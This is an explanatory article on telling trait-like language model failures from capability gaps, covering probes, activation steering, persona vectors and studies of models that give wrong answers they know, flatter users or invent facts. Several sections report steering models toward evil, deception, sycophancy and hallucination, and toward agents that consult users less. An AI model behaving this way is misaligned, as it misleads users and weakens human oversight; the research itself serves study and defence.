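# Which failures of language models behave like character traits and which like capability gaps

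## What makes a failure a trait or a gap

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The models' mistakes include invented facts, flattery of the user and false reports that work is finished. Two mistakes that look the same can have different causes.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked the small open model Llama-3.1-8B six times for Greenland's national animal, and each time it correctly answered "polar bear". When they added an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate before the question, the model answered "Arctic fox", although the fact was still in the model. Another model might give the same wrong answer because its training never connected Greenland with polar bears, and a reader could not distinguish the two failures from the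 answers alone.

A *trait-like failure* is one that the model has the knowledge or skill to avoid, and that changes when someone changes the model's dispositions, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. A *capability gap* is a failure that occurs because the model lacks the necessary knowledge or skill. Llama's Arctic fox failure meets the first condition for a trait-like failure, since the model had the fact. Testing the second requires an experiment that changes a disposition and checks whether the answer changes too.

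Whether a failure is a trait or a gap affects how to fix it. More training data, a larger model or a search tool can fill a gap, but they may do little for a model that has learned the right answer and gives a different one. Many failures involve both. A model that invents a biography for an obscure person lacks the facts, which is a gap, but it could have said so, and whether it does depends partly on its disposition.

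Researchers who measure AI systems draw nearly the same line between capabilities and propensities: what a system can do and what it tends to do, as *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) puts it. The contrast has a mathematical form. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula of mental testing, in which a test-taker of capability θ faces a question of difficulty b:

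P(success) = σ(k(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The constant k sets how steeply the curve climbs. With k = 1, a capability equal to the difficulty gives a 50 percent chance of success, a capability two units higher gives 88 percent, and more capability never lowers the chance. For a propensity, the paper multiplies a curve that rises at a lower limit by one that falls at an upper limit, so success is likely only between the two limits. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The $30 gamble is the best of these, worth $15 on average. A model that is too cautious takes the sure $10, and one that is not cautious enough takes the $500 gamble. Willingness to answer questions fits the same scheme. A model with too little of it withholds answers it could have given correctly, and a model with too much makes confident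 claims it cannot support.

### Untrue answers and dishonest ones

The distinction predates most of the experiments. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) calls an AI system truthful if it states only what is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. A model that associates Greenland with the Arctic fox, and answers accordingly, is honest but deluded. Llama-3.1-8B, which has stored the polar bear as the answer but gives a different one, is dishonest by this definition. Simhi and colleagues use "dishonest" in this sense, which does not imply an aim to mislead. *Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) built on these definitions by dividing failures of truthfulness into capability failures and dishonesty, and pointed out that a benchmark that only marks answers right or wrong cannot separate the two.

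Defining honesty as saying what one believes requires a way to tell what a model believes. Evans and colleagues took no firm position on how to do this, but they expected a good method to identify beliefs that predict the system's behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond to the computations causing that behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concedes that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) calls the definition overly simplistic and argues for a more demanding standard. The simple definition is enough for sorting failures, provided that someone can find out what the model believes.

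### Activations, directions and steering

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model gains most of its facts and skills by learning to predict the next word across a huge and varied body of text. Post-training then adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that govern its computation, using example answers or people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from post-training. The division is rough, since post-training can also teach skills and a model can pick up habits from pretraining text.

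A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, often thousands of them. Each layer of the model in turn adds something to the list, and the model predicts the next word from the final list. The intermediate lists are the *activations*. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A *direction* is a vector in that space along which some property increases or decreases. Researchers have found directions for properties including truthfulness, refusal and sentiment (Braun, 2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*).

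Two tools use directions. A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to read a property from activations. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. Turner and colleagues, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), took the direction from a single pair of opposed prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged over many pairs, which helps to cancel whatever is peculiar to one wording. The resulting vector is the mean activation with the behaviour minus the mean activation without it:

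v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

h' = h + a·v

Here h is the activation at some layer, h' is the activation after steering, and the number a sets the strength. A positive a steers the model towards the behaviour, and a negative a steers it away.

Suppose the behaviour is flattery and each activation has only two numbers. Two flattering answers have activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 2). Two plain answers have activations (1, 2) and (3, 4), with mean (2, 3). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives v = (3, −1). If the model's activation is h = (2, 2) just before it answers a new question, steering with a = 1 moves h to (5, 1), among the flattering answers, and steering with a = −1 moves it to (−1, 3), on the far side of the plain ones.

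The same vector v can serve as a probe. An activation's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in v. The flattering answers score 11 and 15 and the plain ones 1 and 5, so a cutoff of 8 separates them. The new activation scores 4 before steering, which counts as plain, and 14 after steering with a = 1, which counts as flattering.

### Five tests

With these tools, and some that need no access to the inside of the model, one can put five questions to any failure:

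1. Does the model get it right under another prompt?
2. Can a probe read the behaviour from the activations?
3. Does steering change the behaviour in both directions?
4. Does the failure move together with other behaviours?
5. Does it fade as models become more capable?

A clear trait would give four times yes and then no. Real cases are seldom so tidy, and each test can mislead.

### Trying another prompt

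The most direct evidence that a model has the knowledge to answer a question is a right answer when the question is worded differently. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the 2021 paper on OpenAI's early programming model Codex, uses a broader test. It counts a model as capable of a task if prompting, a little extra training or direct edits to the model can bring out the performance, as long as the technique draws on a latent ability rather than adding a new one. In the paper's main example, the researchers showed Codex three solved problems before a new one. Codex wrote worse code when the solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

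The paper notes that a strange enough prompt may disrupt a model so much that it really cannot do the task in that setting. The paper considers this unlikely to explain much here, because ordinary buggy code was common in the training data.

Cognitive scientists describe the general problem as one of distinguishing competence from performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who does well by cheating and a well-prepared student who does badly because of panic. It notes that language model researchers mostly worry about good performance without competence and overlook competence hidden by poor performance. A single right answer may be luck, which is why repeated tries matter, but repeated wrong answers do not prove a capability gap either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that cannot produce the required answer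 format but still assigns the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

### Reading the behaviour from activations

The evidence that a failure is trait-like is stronger if a probe can recover the right answer while the model is writing a wrong one. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that some of this information may be left over from earlier processing and no longer used. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) identifies this disconnect between the probe and the model as a main limitation of the method.

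In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told the open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge statements incorrectly, and used a probe to read the truth from its activations. With a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations into thousands of separate features, they ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each. Two features were in the top 16 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent.

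Even the features that had a real effect did not turn honesty on or off. Among 800 statements, 86 answers changed from true to false and only 4 changed the other way, and the model became no more accurate.

A property may be present in a model's activations even if a probe can't read it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. When the researchers swapped some of the models' activations, the count changed, even though probes could recover little about the count from those activations. A probe result is therefore a hypothesis about what drives a behaviour, and researchers have to intervene on the model to test it.

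### Steering in both directions

Steering is such an intervention. Steering a model away from a failure is more informative than steering it towards one, since many disturbances will make a model wrong. For that reason, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares its vectors with random ones of the same length. A vector that averages over many questions carries no information about Greenland's animals, so if subtracting it makes the model answer "polar bear" again, the fact was most likely in the model already. Simhi and colleagues base their own check on this argument.

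A failure may be trait-like even when steering does not change it. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports vectors that worked on average but moved 29 to 43 percent of individual samples the wrong way. Braun examined 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality and found steering more reliable where the differences between paired activations pointed the same way, and where activations with and without the behaviour separated cleanly along the vector. Steering may miss a disposition that does not lie along a straight line in the model's activations.

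Even if a steering vector can produce a failure, ordinary failures may not arise through the same process. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. The set of possible prompts is countable, each prompt leads to its own points in a continuous space, and the chance that adding the steering vector to one such point lands exactly on another is zero. Under the theorem alone, a steered state could still be very close to a natural one and lead to the same behaviour. But the researchers also searched for matching prompts in three widely used models, and the candidates stayed well away from the steered states. They compare steering to a brain-computer interface that moves a muscle by outside stimulation.

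Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an intervention can open a route that the model does not normally use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first differs between two prompts but has no effect on the output. The second can change the output but is zero for both prompts. The two activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If we shift the second activation along the diagonal direction (1, 1) until its position in that direction matches the first's, it becomes (0, 1). The output changes, so the diagonal appears to carry the property that differs between the prompts, even though the number that changed the output is zero for both prompts when the model runs normally.

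The difference of the two activations, (2, 0), would have avoided this problem, so steering by mean differences is less prone to it than methods that search for the direction with the largest effect. The problem can still occur. If the means differ by (2, 0.1), steering with a = 10 moves the idle number by 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found effects of this kind for learned interventions in unmodified models on natural tasks.

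Evidence about a direction's role in ordinary failures has to come from failures that occur without steering. The direction should already be active during those failures, and subtracting it should fix them. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports such activity for character traits, whose directions become active before the response begins on prompts that go on to elicit the trait.

### Moving together and fading

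When a change in one failure brings changes in others that call for different knowledge, a shared disposition is a likely explanation. A missing fact about Greenland, for example, should not affect how much a model flatters. Anthropic found that training two small models on mistaken answers to math problems made them more sycophantic and more prone to invent facts, and made some of their answers malicious. General damage could produce the same pattern, because a model that has lost ability across the board gets worse at many things at once. Anthropic also found that steering against a bad trait after training made a model less capable, so this kind of comparison needs a separate measure of ability. Some dispositions are also too narrow for this test to detect. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured a preference for red objects over blue ones, which need not be linked to any other behavior.

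The test of time follows from their two curves, since rising capability should close a gap but need not move a propensity into the right band. It can even make a failure worse, as in the Codex experiment, where the shortfall after buggy examples grew with model size. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By their measure, 44 percent had expired. Most of these were capability failures such as miscounting letters, while those that persisted were mostly preferences and judgements.

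That fits the prediction, but six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception also no longer held, including that models abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. Newer models differ from older ones in post-training as well as ability, and developers can train against a well-known fault. So a failure that disappears from one generation to the next may have been a capability gap that closed or a trait that developers trained away.

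## Steering many behaviours with one method

Most steering studies cover a narrow set of behaviours. In August 2025 Anthropic published an automated method for making a steering direction from a written description of any character trait. Other researchers have since used this method, or a similar one, on dozens of behaviours, so we can compare the ones that respond to steering with the ones that don't.

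### The persona-vector method

Anthropic calls these directions *persona vectors*. Making one takes five steps:

1. A researcher names a trait and describes it in a sentence or two.
2. From the description, an automated pipeline writes instructions that call for the trait and instructions that call for its opposite.
3. The model answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction.
4. The researcher takes the difference of mean activations between the answers that show the trait and those that don't.
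5. To test the vector, the researcher steers the model with it on new questions and checks whether the trait appears.

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the original recipe as using five pairs of instructions and 20 questions, which makes 200 combinations. One question for the trait "evil" is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an evil answer, which is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Only answers that pass on both scores count towards the averages.

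Anthropic focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, adding the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector made them invent information. Subtracting a vector reversed a trait that earlier training had instilled. Anthropic also added vectors during training to keep a model from acquiring the trait.

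In another experiment, which involved no steering, Anthropic's researchers used a trait's persona vector to rank real conversations by how much they expected training on each one to strengthen the trait. Models trained on the top-ranked conversations showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones. The vectors therefore track something that affects ordinary training, which partly addresses the concern that steering creates states no prompt could produce.

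Because the vector comes from the model's own answers, the procedure can only make vectors for traits the model can already show when told to, not for abilities it lacks.

### Fifty behaviours in one small model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, applied the method to 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They added each vector at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. For comparison, they gave the same model a plain prompt of the form "You are [description]" followed by the question. The behaviours fell into five groups, and the paper gives average trait scores for four of them:

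| Group | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | deception, sycophancy, hallucination | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth group was rules of style and format, and its results varied widely. Steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for writing in capital letters.

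As Bas and Novak raised the steering strength from 1 to 20, trait scores rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths, and then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout, to almost nothing at the highest strengths. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence over all trials, while prompted answers scored about 80 and 88.

Steering did not work noticeably better for behaviours where the examples with and without the behaviour lay further apart. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between this separation and the trait score was −0.045. With so few data points, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.25, which rules out a strong link but not a modest one. Braun's finding that steering is more reliable where activations separate cleanly is compatible with this, because two groups can have distant averages and still overlap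 if each is widely scattered. For the vegan persona, vectors made from more examples allowed stronger steering before the answers became incoherent.

### Do the scores separate disposition from knowledge?

Bas and Novak argue from their results that steering can shift a disposition such as neuroticism but cannot supply the knowledge needed to speak as Marie Curie. If they are right, steering would be a convenient way to sort failures into traits and capability gaps.

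The scores do not show whether steering can supply missing facts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.1 on public figures when a one-line prompt told it whom to play, so it already had the facts and mannerisms needed to score well. Its score under steering was low because the vector failed to bring out this knowledge, not because of a capability gap. Testing whether steering can supply a missing fact would require questions that the model gets wrong under every prompt, and the study has none.

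Still, it probably can't, because a vector averaged over many questions does not contain the answers to particular ones, as in the example of Greenland's national animal. It might make the model more likely to talk about radium, but it cannot supply the details of Curie's life.

The boundary also depends heavily on how well prompting worked. Under steering, misalignment behaviours scored only about four points higher than persona archetypes. They fall on opposite sides of the boundary mainly because prompting worked much better for personas such as a pirate than for misbehaviour such as deception. Developers train chatbots not to deceive, so a model may follow a prompt to play a pirate more readily than a prompt to deceive. That would make steering look good at producing misbehaviour for a reason unrelated to knowledge. The results on format don't fit the boundary either, since writing in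 capitals requires no facts.

Lost coherence is another possible explanation. Gloom or hostility can come through in rambling text, but an impression of Marie Curie has to make sense and stay on the subject. Bas and Novak acknowledge that their judge may have rewarded caricature. Izawa and colleagues examined the loss of coherence directly, using six traits in the same two models that Anthropic used, and measured knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Even at steering strengths that made the models' prose incoherent, MMLU scores fell by no more than half a percent for every vector except hallucination. A steered model can therefore retain its knowledge but lose the ability to write sensibly about it, and a failed impression of Marie Curie would look roughly like this.

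Izawa and colleagues then looked for a place to steer with fewer side effects. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Three heads in a single layer contributed most to all six traits. At settings that kept coherence at 80 or above, steering only these heads in the Qwen model gave an average humour score of 60.7, compared with 17.8 for the usual method. When the researchers told the model to show a trait and switched off the heads that contributed most, the trait score dropped sharply, but MMLU and coherence stayed level. This supports the idea that a model's manner is partly separate from its knowledge better than the comparison between personality traits and public figures does. The separation was less clear for harmful traits, where turning up the trait through these heads sometimes lowered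 MMLU scores more than the usual method did. Izawa and colleagues did not try public figures with this method, so we don't know whether a better-placed vector could produce a convincing Curie.

Parts of the pattern hold in other models. *The Steerable Self* reports that in small Llama models, adding vectors moved the Big Five personality traits up and down more consistently than other interventions did. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found hallucination among the five most steerable of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B, and sycophancy among the top five in gpt-oss-20b. But of 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in the Qwen model and only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. The weak results for public figures come from one layer of one small model, and the ranking of groups changes even within Bas and Novak's paper. When they varied the steering strength, personality and misalignment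 traits peaked lower than archetypes, the reverse of the order in the table. In January 2026 they retitled the paper *What Can We Actually Steer?*, and its abstract claims only that success depends heavily on the type of behaviour.

### Trait directions early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when trait directions first appear. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout training, and made vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in pretraining. A model at that stage does not follow instructions, so they had it continue a description of a character. In one description, "Alex" intends to cause harm and has just found a neighbour's wallet.

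Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. They may exist even earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent sentences. Vectors from early snapshots also steered the finished chatbot, although the vectors' direction changed considerably over pretraining. The similarity between the earliest and final vectors was about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

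Post-training weakened the traits without removing the directions. Training on example answers weakened only impoliteness. Steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective at the next stage, where the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Results were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus-8B, except that most of its early vectors for evil hardly worked on the finished chatbot.

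OLMo could be fully steered towards evil after about 12 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pretraining, but humour had barely emerged by the end. The researchers argue that malice emerged earlier because it is common online and simple to express, whereas humour takes a skill that the model was still acquiring. If so, a missing skill can limit a trait, because a steering vector cannot make a model funny before it can write a joke. Apertus complicates this account, because it was easier to steer towards humour than OLMo even though it was rarely funny when prompted to be.

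### Traits of agents

Language models increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as web search and code. Zeng and colleagues included nine agentic traits among their 53, such as being resourceful, autonomous and goal-oriented. They called a trait "natural" if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points. All nine were natural in both Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Steering raised their scores by an average of only 3.8 points in the first model and 2.4 in the second, while it raised exaggeration by more than 40 points in each.

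A trait that starts at 90 has only 10 points left to gain, so a small gain does not show that the trait is fixed. Subtracting the vectors would be a better test, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically. Failing to make a vector also does not show that the model lacks the disposition. When they asked gpt-oss-20b for evil answers, it refused, so they had no examples to average. But when they took a vector from a version of the model that someone had retrained to be less scrupulous and added it to the original, the evil score reached about 62.

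This study used questions about how an agent would proceed, whereas Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, counted what an agent did. Yap made vectors for five traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a larger model, by training probes on sparse autoencoder features and converting them into directions. The model worked through 50 scenarios under 36 conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. Without steering, 78 percent of its tool calls were requests for help from the user. With the autonomy vector at strength 2, these requests fell from about one per run to one in eight runs, and other tool calls rose from 0.3 to 2.1 per run. At strengths above 5 the model stopped working, so the inverted U is not limited to small models.

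Yap's vectors for tool use and deference had weaker effects, and those for persistence and risk-taking failed. The vectors that worked all had much the same effect, making the model act more on its own and consult the user less. The five named traits therefore may not correspond to five separate dispositions inside the model.

Risk-taking is another trait that a probe could predict but not control. Probes for risk-taking and tool use, both on the same layer, predicted their traits almost equally well, accounting for 79.5 and 79.2 percent of the variation. The tool-use vector changed what the model did. The risk vector made the model ask for help less often but did not make it act more on its own initiative.

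### What a model says about itself and what it does

The most careful comparison between a model's words and its actions also concerns risk-taking. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two gambling tasks from psychology, in which a player decides how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon, and risks a loss by going too far. They measured self-description with two questionnaires. The researchers read the probability of each possible answer directly, so they didn't need a judge model.

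They made directions in nine ways, which fall into four families based on their source: descriptions of a risk-taking person (including one made by the persona-vector recipe), broad personality profiles that never mention risk, instructions for a particular task, and the model's own choices in that task. They counted an effect as real only if it exceeded the average effect of random directions by 3.5 times the spread of those random effects.

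Directions from personal descriptions and personality profiles changed how the models described themselves in 31 of 40 tests, but changed how they gambled in none of 40. Directions from the models' own choices changed the gambling in all 16 tests, with a median effect 42 times the spread of the effects of random directions, and barely affected the questionnaire answers. A direction made from one gambling task kept only 7 percent of its effect when applied to the other.

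Directions from task instructions seemed to affect both. But an instruction such as "Flip as many cards as possible" also suggests a large number, and a model that merely favours large numbers will turn over more cards. When the researchers removed these cues from the vectors, only 32 percent of the effect on gambling remained, too little to count as a real effect.

The directions for saying and doing were close to perpendicular, so the researchers could mix them freely:

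v = (1 − β)B + sβS

Here B is a direction that changes behaviour, S is one that changes self-description, β sets the mix, and s is either +1 or −1. The researchers scaled the mixture, v, to a standard length. Take B = (1, 0), S = (0, 1) and β = 0.5. With s = +1, the mixture before scaling is (0.5, 0.5), which pushes the model to gamble more and to call itself bolder. With s = −1, it is (0.5, −0.5), which pushes the model to gamble more but call itself more cautious. In the experiments, matched mixtures (s = +1) moved behaviour and self-description in the same direction 91 percent of the time. Opposed mixtures (s = −1) moved them in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model.

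This is a problem for any test of character that relies on what a model says about itself. It may affect the highest score in Bas and Novak's table, because a model can sound neurotic or extraverted without acting any differently. But the gap between self-description and behaviour does not always appear. Yap's autonomy vector, made from prompts that called for more or less autonomy, changed the agent's actions. Kocielnik and colleagues studied a single trait in small models, and each gamble was one decision rather than a long task. They also cite earlier work in which training a model on risky choices led it to describe itself as risk-seeking, so training may be able to link self-description to behaviour.

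### What a hallucination direction shows

Hallucination is less exposed to this problem, because a model that invents a source has actually hallucinated and not just described hallucinating. It was also among the easiest behaviours to increase. Steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points over prompting in Bas and Novak's study, and by about 39 points over the unsteered model in Qwen3-8B. Changing the models' internal state was evidently enough to make them invent more than they usually do, and in that respect hallucination behaves like a trait.

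Turning the direction down need not supply facts. One of Zeng and colleagues' questions for this trait asks for the main points of Einstein's unpublished paper on telepathy. They describe the trait by contrasting a model that fabricates details with one that admits uncertainty and declines to answer when it lacks evidence. Neither response requires any knowledge of the paper. A vector made from that contrast runs from declining to inventing, not from wrong answers to right ones. Anthropic's search through real conversations is consistent with this, since examples in which a model answered a vague question anyway promoted hallucination.

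MMLU partly tests whether subtracting the hallucination vector lets a model use knowledge it otherwise doesn't show. The exam is multiple-choice, so it rewards knowledge and gives no credit for declining to answer, and the score should rise if the model gains access to more facts. Izawa and colleagues steered in both directions and reported no such gain. Hallucination was the only trait whose vector lowered the score by more than half a percent.

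The effect of subtraction should therefore depend on whether the model has learned the right answer. If it has, but tends to make something up instead, reducing that tendency could lead it to answer correctly. If it hasn't, the best result is "I don't know". None of these studies separated questions by whether the model had learned the answer, so their hallucination scores mix the two cases.

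## Wrong answers when the model knows the right one

To separate ignorance from other causes of error, an experiment has to establish what a model knows before the model makes a mistake. Simhi and colleagues did this for three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3) using two large sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

### Sorting questions into known and unknown

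The researchers asked each model every question six times, once with the model always picking the most likely next token and five times with some randomness. They counted a question as known if all six answers matched the reference answer exactly, and as unknown if none did. Each model knew about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and about a third of the harder Natural Questions. Fewer than 6 percent of questions fell in between, and they excluded those.

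They then asked the known questions again with different text before them. Some prompts called for accurate, factual answers. Others imitated a particular kind of speaker, such as a hesitant one or an ordinary user asking for help. The prompt that most encouraged mistakes contained deliberate typing errors and described two students in a hard exam, Alice, who asks the questions, and Bob, the weaker student, who only needs to pass. Across all these prompts, the models gave wrong answers to between 3.7 and 13.9 percent of the questions they knew. Llama's switch from polar bear to Arctic fox was one such error. In another, Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean.

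The prompt demanding accuracy prevented few of the errors that the exam prompt allowed. It should have prevented many if the models made these errors through a lack of care. The exam prompt produced more errors for every model on both collections, but the difference was always under three percentage points. Llama, for example, missed 5.3 percent of known TriviaQA questions when told to be accurate and 6.2 percent when playing Bob, and the typing errors may account for some of the difference. Most of the errors seem to come from changing the prompt at all, whatever attitude it conveys. The new prompts also gave the model one solved example instead of three, which may have caused some of the errors.

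The errors also varied by prompt and by model instead of falling on a fixed set of shaky facts. The same model's errors under two kinds of prompt overlapped by 0.29 to 0.47, on a scale from 0 (no errors in common) to 1 (identical errors). The errors of two different models overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16 on questions both models knew.

### What steering recovers

To check the sorting, Simhi and colleagues steered the models away from their errors. They steered at the 48 attention heads whose activations best separated right answers from wrong ones. Each steering vector was the mean activation on factual answers minus the mean on hallucinated ones, taken at the last token of each answer. They made one vector from errors on known questions and another from errors on unknown questions, and tested each on new errors of the same kind. The table gives the range across the four kinds of prompt.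 The steering results are for TriviaQA.

| Model | Known questions missed, TriviaQA | Known questions missed, Natural Questions | Known-question errors corrected by steering | Unknown-question errors corrected by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7–4.2% | 7.1–9.0% | 18.1–21.2% | 4.7–6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9–6.2% | 10.6–13.9% | 13.4–16.8% | 4.7–7.5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.9–6.4% | 9.2–12.5% | 13.6–18.5% | 6.2–7.4% |

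Steering corrected roughly two to four times as many errors on known questions as on unknown ones. An averaged vector supplies no facts, so the corrections must come from facts the model has stored or from lucky guesses. If the sorting into known and unknown questions were meaningless, both groups would contain the same mix of stored and missing facts, and steering should correct them at about the same rate.

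That supports the sorting, but it is weaker evidence that the errors are trait-like. Almost any disturbance might restore a right answer that only narrowly lost to a wrong one, but none can reliably produce a fact the model lacks. The errors are trait-like only if the particular direction matters, and a comparison with random vectors of the same strength would show how much it does.

Around four fifths or more of the errors on known questions remained after steering. One likely reason is that a single vector pushes every question the same way, while the competing answer differs between questions. A vector that favors "Indian Ocean" over "Pacific Ocean" may not favor "pentahedron" over "pentagon". Another likely reason is that the activations came from the end of the answer, after the model had chosen it, so the vector may partly reflect that an answer was wrong and have little to do with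 how the model chose it.

Another result fits this explanation. Simhi and colleagues trained probes on one kind of prompt to detect errors on questions whose answers the model knew, also using activations at the end of the answer. For Llama on TriviaQA, the probes' performance fell by less than five points on the other kinds of prompt, even though different prompts caused errors on different questions. These errors evidently share a pattern in the activations, but shifting the activations away from that pattern fixes only a minority of them.

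### Confident errors

An error is easier to catch if the model was unsure. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy, which groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that minimized the total number of right answers classed as uncertain and wrong answers classed as certain. Suppose three right answers have certainties of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and three wrong ones have 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. With a cutoff of 0.45, the only misclassified answer is the wrong one at 0.9, which counts as a confident error.

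Confident errors made up between 9 and 43 percent of the errors on questions whose answers the model knew, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. They were also more stable across prompts than other errors. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by 0.26 to 0.41, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for randomly chosen errors. Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more certain.

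Post-training makes models more confident in their wrong answers. In the base Mistral model, before post-training, about a fifth of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, studied the same effect in Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. Just before a model answered, they added up the probability of every token that could begin a correct answer. In one case, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and its total probability of 0.50 was split among "Saint" (0.24), "C" (0.13), "St" (0.12) and a small remainder. The model instead began with "Mos", which had a probability of 0.31, less than the correct answer's total but more than any one of its possible first tokens.

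The instruction-trained models assigned a total probability of at least 0.2 to the right answer in 16 to 47 percent of the cases they got wrong, and the share rose with model size. That range overstates how often the models knew the right answer, because in about four fifths of these cases the first token fitted a correct answer and the error came later. When a model wrote "Adam Levine" for "Adam Smith", for example, the probability on "Adam" may have been for Adam Levine. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. The clearer cases, in which the first token fitted no correct answer, made up 3 to 10 percent of all errors.

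In those cleaner cases, the average probability of the wrong first token rose with size in the instruction-trained models, from about 0.3 to 0.57 for Qwen and 0.49 for Llama. In base models it stayed near 0.3 at every size. The largest instruction-trained models had mostly stopped splitting the right answer's probability among different spellings, but they gave a wrong answer even more probability. Post-training therefore changes how confident a model is in a wrong answer. This confidence looks more like a disposition than the errors themselves do.

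Simhi and colleagues also tested existing remedies on the confident errors. Most of these remedies aim to make the model decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Prompting the model to reflect on its answer worked worst. Methods that decline when certainty is low worked well on errors in general but much less well on confident ones, partly because the researchers had selected those errors for their high certainty. Probes on the model's activations worked almost as well on confident errors as on errors in general. Training a probe on a sample with extra confident errors improved on existing methods by 1 to 5 percent, but it still missed many confident errors.

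### Six failures do not prove a fact is missing

Six tries can easily miss a stored fact. The five random tries used a temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probability and rescales the results, making likely tokens even likelier. Suppose a model gives the right one-token answer a probability of 30 percent and a wrong one 70 percent. After squaring, the right answer has a chance of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16 percent. The try without randomness always misses it, and all five random tries miss it 43 percent of the time. This setting makes a model repeat itself, which may partly explain why the model got few questions right on some tries and wrong on others.

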